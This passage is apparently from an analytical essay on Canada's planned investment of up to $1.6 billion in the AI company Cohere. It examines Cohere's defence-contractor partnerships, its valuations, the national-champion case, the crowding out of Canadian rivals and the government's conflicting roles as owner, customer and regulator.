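Cohere's defence partners include Thales, Germany's TKMS, Sweden's Saab and South Korea's Hanwha. All four have sold equipment or services to the Canadian Armed Forces or are trying to, according to The Logic's report on the ISED contract. They need to do business with Canadian companies to win large contracts and to meet their obligations afterwards. An AI company is a convenient partner because a shipbuilder can add Cohere to a bid without moving a factory, and the agreement costs little until someone places an order.

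Cohere also has political support. Around the autumn of 2025, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly said of Cohere, "we will make it a Canadian champion" (Scott, 2026, *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*). Her statement gave foreign bidders a good reason to approach Cohere before smaller Canadian companies with equally suitable software.

The submarine competition shows that such a partnership can reveal little about the technology. Cohere had partnered with both finalists, TKMS and Hanwha, so it would have been on the winning side whichever one Canada chose. Canada chose TKMS in July 2026, but Cohere's involvement is unlikely to have decided the contest unless it had offered one bidder much more than the other.

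Cohere's role on the submarines remains unconfirmed. In November 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) listed TKMS among the companies that had adopted Cohere's platforms. Adoption goes further than a memorandum, but TKMS could be using the software for office work in Germany, such as searching contracts. A subcontract for a named system on the Canadian submarines would confirm Cohere's role.

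The software may still be good. A contractor risks its reputation by bringing a navy a useless product, and a language model that runs on the customer's own computers suits military work. But the contractors' choices don't show that Cohere's product is better than the alternatives, because the contractors had other reasons to choose it. Lockheed Martin, which has similar obligations, picked Contextere for its Hercules project, so Cohere isn't the automatic choice.

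Better evidence would come from a contractor that used Cohere's agents on another country's ships, where Canadian obligations and ministers don't matter. Calian provides slightly better evidence than the foreign companies because it is already Canadian. But it also wants to sell to Ottawa, and Hemmadi observed that Cohere, "championed by the federal government", had become an AI of choice for such companies.

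### The federal investment of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Carney committed the government to investing up to $1.6 billion in Cohere in exchange for shares. Scott called it probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. In July, Solomon had already discussed a shift from supporting startups to owning parts of them (Cole, 2026, *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*).

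The federal government had already promised Cohere up to $240 million for computing in March 2025. *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers* (Hemmadi, 2025) listed three federal bodies among the company's investors: the Business Development Bank of Canada, Export Development Canada and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board. Federal institutions therefore already owned part of Cohere when it announced its partnership with Thales in December 2025. The new investment is much bigger, and ministers chose it themselves.

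#### The conditions

The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement lists Cohere's commitments, some of them more precise than others.

| Commitment | Deadline | How demanding it looks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada | 2030 | Large for a company that had 450 employees in 2025, less so for one raising $7 billion |
| At least $1.7 billion for additional computing in Canada | 2030 | Cohere plans to spend $4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031 |
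| Canadian incorporation and headquarters | None given | Easy to check, but a headquarters can be small |
| Research partnerships and openings for students and graduates | None given | No amounts |
| Work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None given | Cohere does this already |

The $4 billion figure comes from Trinh's report, includes research and covers an extra year, so it isn't directly comparable with the $1.7 billion. Even so, Cohere may have promised the government computing capacity that it was going to buy anyway. The same problem arises with Thales's industrial benefits.

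The government will invest in stages, with regular reporting on Cohere's progress. This is sensible because Ottawa can hold back money if Cohere falls behind. But the government loses this leverage once it has paid the last instalment, and the main deadlines are in 2030. If the final payment comes in 2028, the government will need another penalty for the next two years. The announcement doesn't include the payment dates or any penalties.

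#### Valuations in two currencies

Reports of the deal give different valuations for Cohere, partly because some are in US dollars and partly because some exclude the newly invested money.

| Date | US dollars | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6.8 billion | 9.4 billion |
| September 2025 | 7 billion | 9.7 billion |
| October 2026, without the new money | 20.5 billion | About 28.7 billion |
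| October 2026, with the new money | About 25.5 billion | 35.7 billion |

The August figures come from BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. For October, Dina cited Bloomberg's US$20.5 billion valuation and a full round of up to US$5 billion. Cohere's own target for the round was $7 billion, which implies an exchange rate of $1.40 to the US dollar. At that rate, the two October valuations are consistent.

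For an investor who bought in September 2025, Cohere's value grew to 2.9 times what it was a year earlier, from US$7 billion to US$20.5 billion. The second figure excludes new investment, which makes the company bigger without making existing shares worth more. Comparing $9.7 billion with $35.7 billion gives 3.7 times, which overstates the investor's gain. If the new valuation counts Aleph Alpha, part of the 2.9-fold increase comes from the merger.

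At a valuation of $35.7 billion, an investment of $1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of Cohere, assuming ordinary shares and a full round. Cohere's annual recurring revenue passed US$100 million by August 2025 and grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. If it started that year with US$100 million to US$200 million, it ended with roughly US$265 million to US$530 million. Investors are therefore paying roughly 50 to 100 times annual revenue, a high price that makes sense only if Cohere keeps growing very fast.

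*Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) quotes Carney as saying that the government was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private companies. *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Germany's Schwarz Group led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, which gives Ottawa some protection against overpaying. But Schwarz expects to host Cohere's software in its cloud business, and Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere's models need. Both could accept a high share price because they expect to earn money from Cohere in other ways, which taxpayers can't do.

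#### Whether Ottawa has paid

Some coverage suggests that the purchase is complete. Scott wrote that the government had "cut the cheque", and according to the headline of Trinh's article, taxpayers "now own" part of Cohere. The Prime Minister's announcement, however, calls the investment "planned" and describes payment in stages.

Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close" of the round on the same day, meaning that a first group of investors had completed their part. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that this included "most of it", and Dina named the Government of Canada among the new investors. Ottawa may therefore have paid a first instalment, but the announcements don't confirm a payment or give an amount. Ottawa has committed up to $1.6 billion but has almost certainly not spent that much yet.

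### The argument for a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government favours over its rivals because it wants a domestic company strong enough to compete with the best foreign ones. Favouring can mean investment, contracts, protection from takeovers or help with exports. Ministers have made the case for Cohere in pieces. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Canada needs advanced AI that it controls.
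2. Only a large company can supply it.
3. Without public money, Cohere would stay too small or leave Canada.
4. The government can tell that Cohere is the right company to back.
5. The terms of the deal keep enough of the benefits in Canada.

#### Control and size

In *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, Solomon told Soltys (2026) that Canada would not wait for AI from "people we don't know or don't trust". After the US government removed two Anthropic models from the market in June 2026, this is a reasonable worry, at least for work that involves secret records, such as ship maintenance.

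The claim about size is less convincing. Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne argued that "scale matters" in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI champions (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). Scale does matter for training a leading model, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Carney went further and said that the faster Cohere grows, the more control businesses and governments will have over their data. That doesn't follow, because the navy controls its data by running the software on its own computers, which it could also do with a small company's model.

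A better argument for investing in Cohere is that a navy that depends on the company for twenty years needs it to survive and keep improving its models, which takes money. Command A+ scores far below the leading American models, and without heavy investment the gap would probably grow. But if the strategy requires Cohere to catch up, $7 billion may well not be enough, and the government would face requests for more.

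#### Whether Cohere needed public money

Conservative MP Adam Chambers pointed out that Cohere was attracting billions from private investors and that Canada has very large pension funds, and asked "what's the gap the government was trying to fill" (quoted in McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The government's share is about 23% of the $7-billion target. Without it, Cohere could have raised a smaller round, accepted a lower price or looked for another investor, and none of these would obviously have ruined the company.

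The government replies that money was never the only issue. In *Q&A*, a BetaKit interview (Riehl, 2026), Solomon complained that Canada plants the seed and grows the plant, and then "someone else harvests it", taking the intellectual property and the headquarters. The interviewer had just pointed out that the American chipmaker AMD had acquired Taalas, and that Tenstorrent, another chip company with Canadian founders, is now based in the United States.

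The strongest argument for Canada's stake in Cohere is that it could help keep the company in Toronto. A private investor has no reason to insist on that, so Canada may have to pay for such a promise. A 4.5% stake can't block a sale, but Ottawa can already review foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act. The stake is therefore most useful for preventing a gradual move abroad by the founders, the best researchers and the new offices. Whether the deal would prevent that depends on terms that nobody outside it has seen.

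#### Picking winners

Critics of national champions usually argue that governments are bad at choosing which companies will succeed. Officials know less than investors about a company's prospects, face pressure from lobbyists, and find it hard to admit a mistake after a prime minister has publicly praised the company. Scott reported that policy specialists questioned both the size of the government's bet on Cohere and whether it should be choosing companies at all.

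Cohere's supporters can reply that the government had little choice of company. Cohere is the only Canadian company among the leading developers of language models, and private investors had already backed it. But the government also chose which technology to fund. It put $1.6 billion into language models after Canada lost two chip companies, although chips are the part of a sovereign AI system that Canada would find hardest to replace.

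The government also put the money into one company, giving up the chance to spread its risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had bought 32 stakes of $50 million each, and that every company had a 10% chance of becoming a world leader in its field. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. Cohere alone would need about a 97% chance of success to match that. This calculation overstates the benefit of spreading the money, because $50 million is too little to train a competitive language model, and a bad year for AI would hurt all 32 companies at once.

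Ministers have responded that Cohere is only part of the plan. A Canadian Tech Growth Fund will take stakes in small and medium-sized companies, and the government is setting up a $25-billion sovereign wealth fund to invest alongside the private sector. But the federal stake in Cohere is about three times the size of the growth fund.

Not all the critics oppose state investment. Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, argued that the Cohere deal undermines the case for strategic government investments. His complaint differs from Chambers's, because someone who wants more state investment has an extra reason to object to a deal that might discredit it.

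#### Keeping the benefits in Canada

As a shareholder, Canada gains if Cohere succeeds anywhere, but governments usually want the jobs and skills at home. Cohere plans to spend part of the new money on international expansion. It also bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity startup, in the same month as the federal announcement. Such purchases may strengthen Cohere and raise the value of Canada's shares, but they don't create Canadian jobs.

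Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or if it broke its commitments. She is right to ask, because the commitments bind Cohere only if there is a penalty for breaking them. The Canada Development Investment Corporation, the federal company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms to McIntyre, and Solomon told BetaKit that Canadians shouldn't expect to learn many more details.

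Private companies normally keep the terms confidential when they raise money, and a competitor could use some of the terms against Cohere. The size of the government's stake, the dates of the instalments and the penalty for moving the headquarters seem less useful to a competitor. The Prime Minister promised "regular reporting" but did not say that the reports would be public, which makes the promise less reassuring.

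### Crowding out Canadian rivals

Public support for one company can hurt others that might have done the job better. Cohere can use the government's money to offer higher salaries and lower prices, and investors may no longer want to fund its smaller competitors because the government supports Cohere.

The government can cite its agreement with Coveo, a Montreal company, as evidence that it remains open to other AI companies. The memorandum, announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation* (2025), committed two federal departments to exploring Coveo's products. Coveo sells search technology that helps chatbots give better answers. Cohere's search models do much the same, so the two are partly rivals. But a memorandum costs the government nothing, and Cohere has since received paid contracts and a promise of up to $1.6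 billion.

The best evidence for this objection is that the government bought from Cohere without inviting other bids in all three published cases. The amounts are small, and a quick purchase can be sensible when a department wants to try something, but Cohere is also gaining experience inside the government that its competitors can't get. By the time a department holds a competition, Cohere's software may already be connected to the department's records.

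In defence, crowding out can happen without any federal order. For example, a foreign shipbuilder preparing a bid might have to choose between naming Cohere and naming a small Halifax company that makes a better agent for ship maintenance. If the shipbuilder believes that officials would prefer that business go to a company Canada partly owns, it will choose Cohere. The navy might then get the weaker agent without knowing that a better one existed.

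Thales may have chosen Cohere mainly because it wanted a language model it could run on isolated computers, and Canada had one well-known supplier. Joly's declaration might have played a small part, but the federal investment can't explain the choice because it came later.

### Investor, customer and regulator

Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada, quoted by Soltys, objected that the federal government is starting to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same companies. An owner wants Cohere's sales to rise, a customer wants a low price and the freedom to leave, and a regulator should be willing to impose rules that cost the company money.

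For the navy, the conflict between the government's roles as owner and customer matters most. Suppose Cohere raises the price of its agents by $1 million a year and the navy pays it. If the whole increase were profit, the government's 4.5% share would be only $45,000 a year, so Ottawa would still lose money by overpaying. But at a valuation of 50 to 100 times revenue, an extra $1 million of recurring revenue could add $50 million to $100 million to Cohere's value. The federal stake would rise by $2.2 million to $4.5 million, so on paper the government would gain by overpaying.

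Political pressure is a more realistic danger than financial self-interest. Investors would eventually notice if Cohere's growth came from one of its own shareholders, and a naval officer negotiating a software licence is unlikely to consider the federal balance sheet. But if the AJISS agents saved no time, cancelling them would embarrass ministers who had called Cohere a success story, so officials might extend the trial or not publish the results.

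In September 2026, Carney chose Patrick Pichette, a former Google finance chief, to lead Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency meant to use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. Pichette had been on Cohere's board and had urged the government to declare the company a national champion. According to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026), he told a parliamentary committee in November that he had left the board when he took the job and had not been in contact with the company since. His investments through Inovia Capital, which is taking part in Cohere's new funding round, were to go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks".

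Pichette has left decisions about Cohere to the agency's chief operating officer. This offers some protection, but the officer presumably reports to Pichette and knows his opinion of the company. It would be safer for someone outside the agency to make those decisions. The trust should also have been in place before he started, not about two months later. There is no evidence that Pichette has influenced a purchase from Cohere, and the navy's order came through Thales under a 2017 contract.

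The government can fairly reply that a separate federal corporation negotiated the investment, private investors bought shares in the same round, and the officials who buy software don't manage the stake. Governments elsewhere also own parts of companies that they regulate and buy from. But such arrangements depend on outsiders being able to check them, and the terms of this one are secret. For the AJISS work, the navy could test Cohere's agents and at least one other model on the same old defect reports, and have someone with no financial stake in Cohere publish the results.
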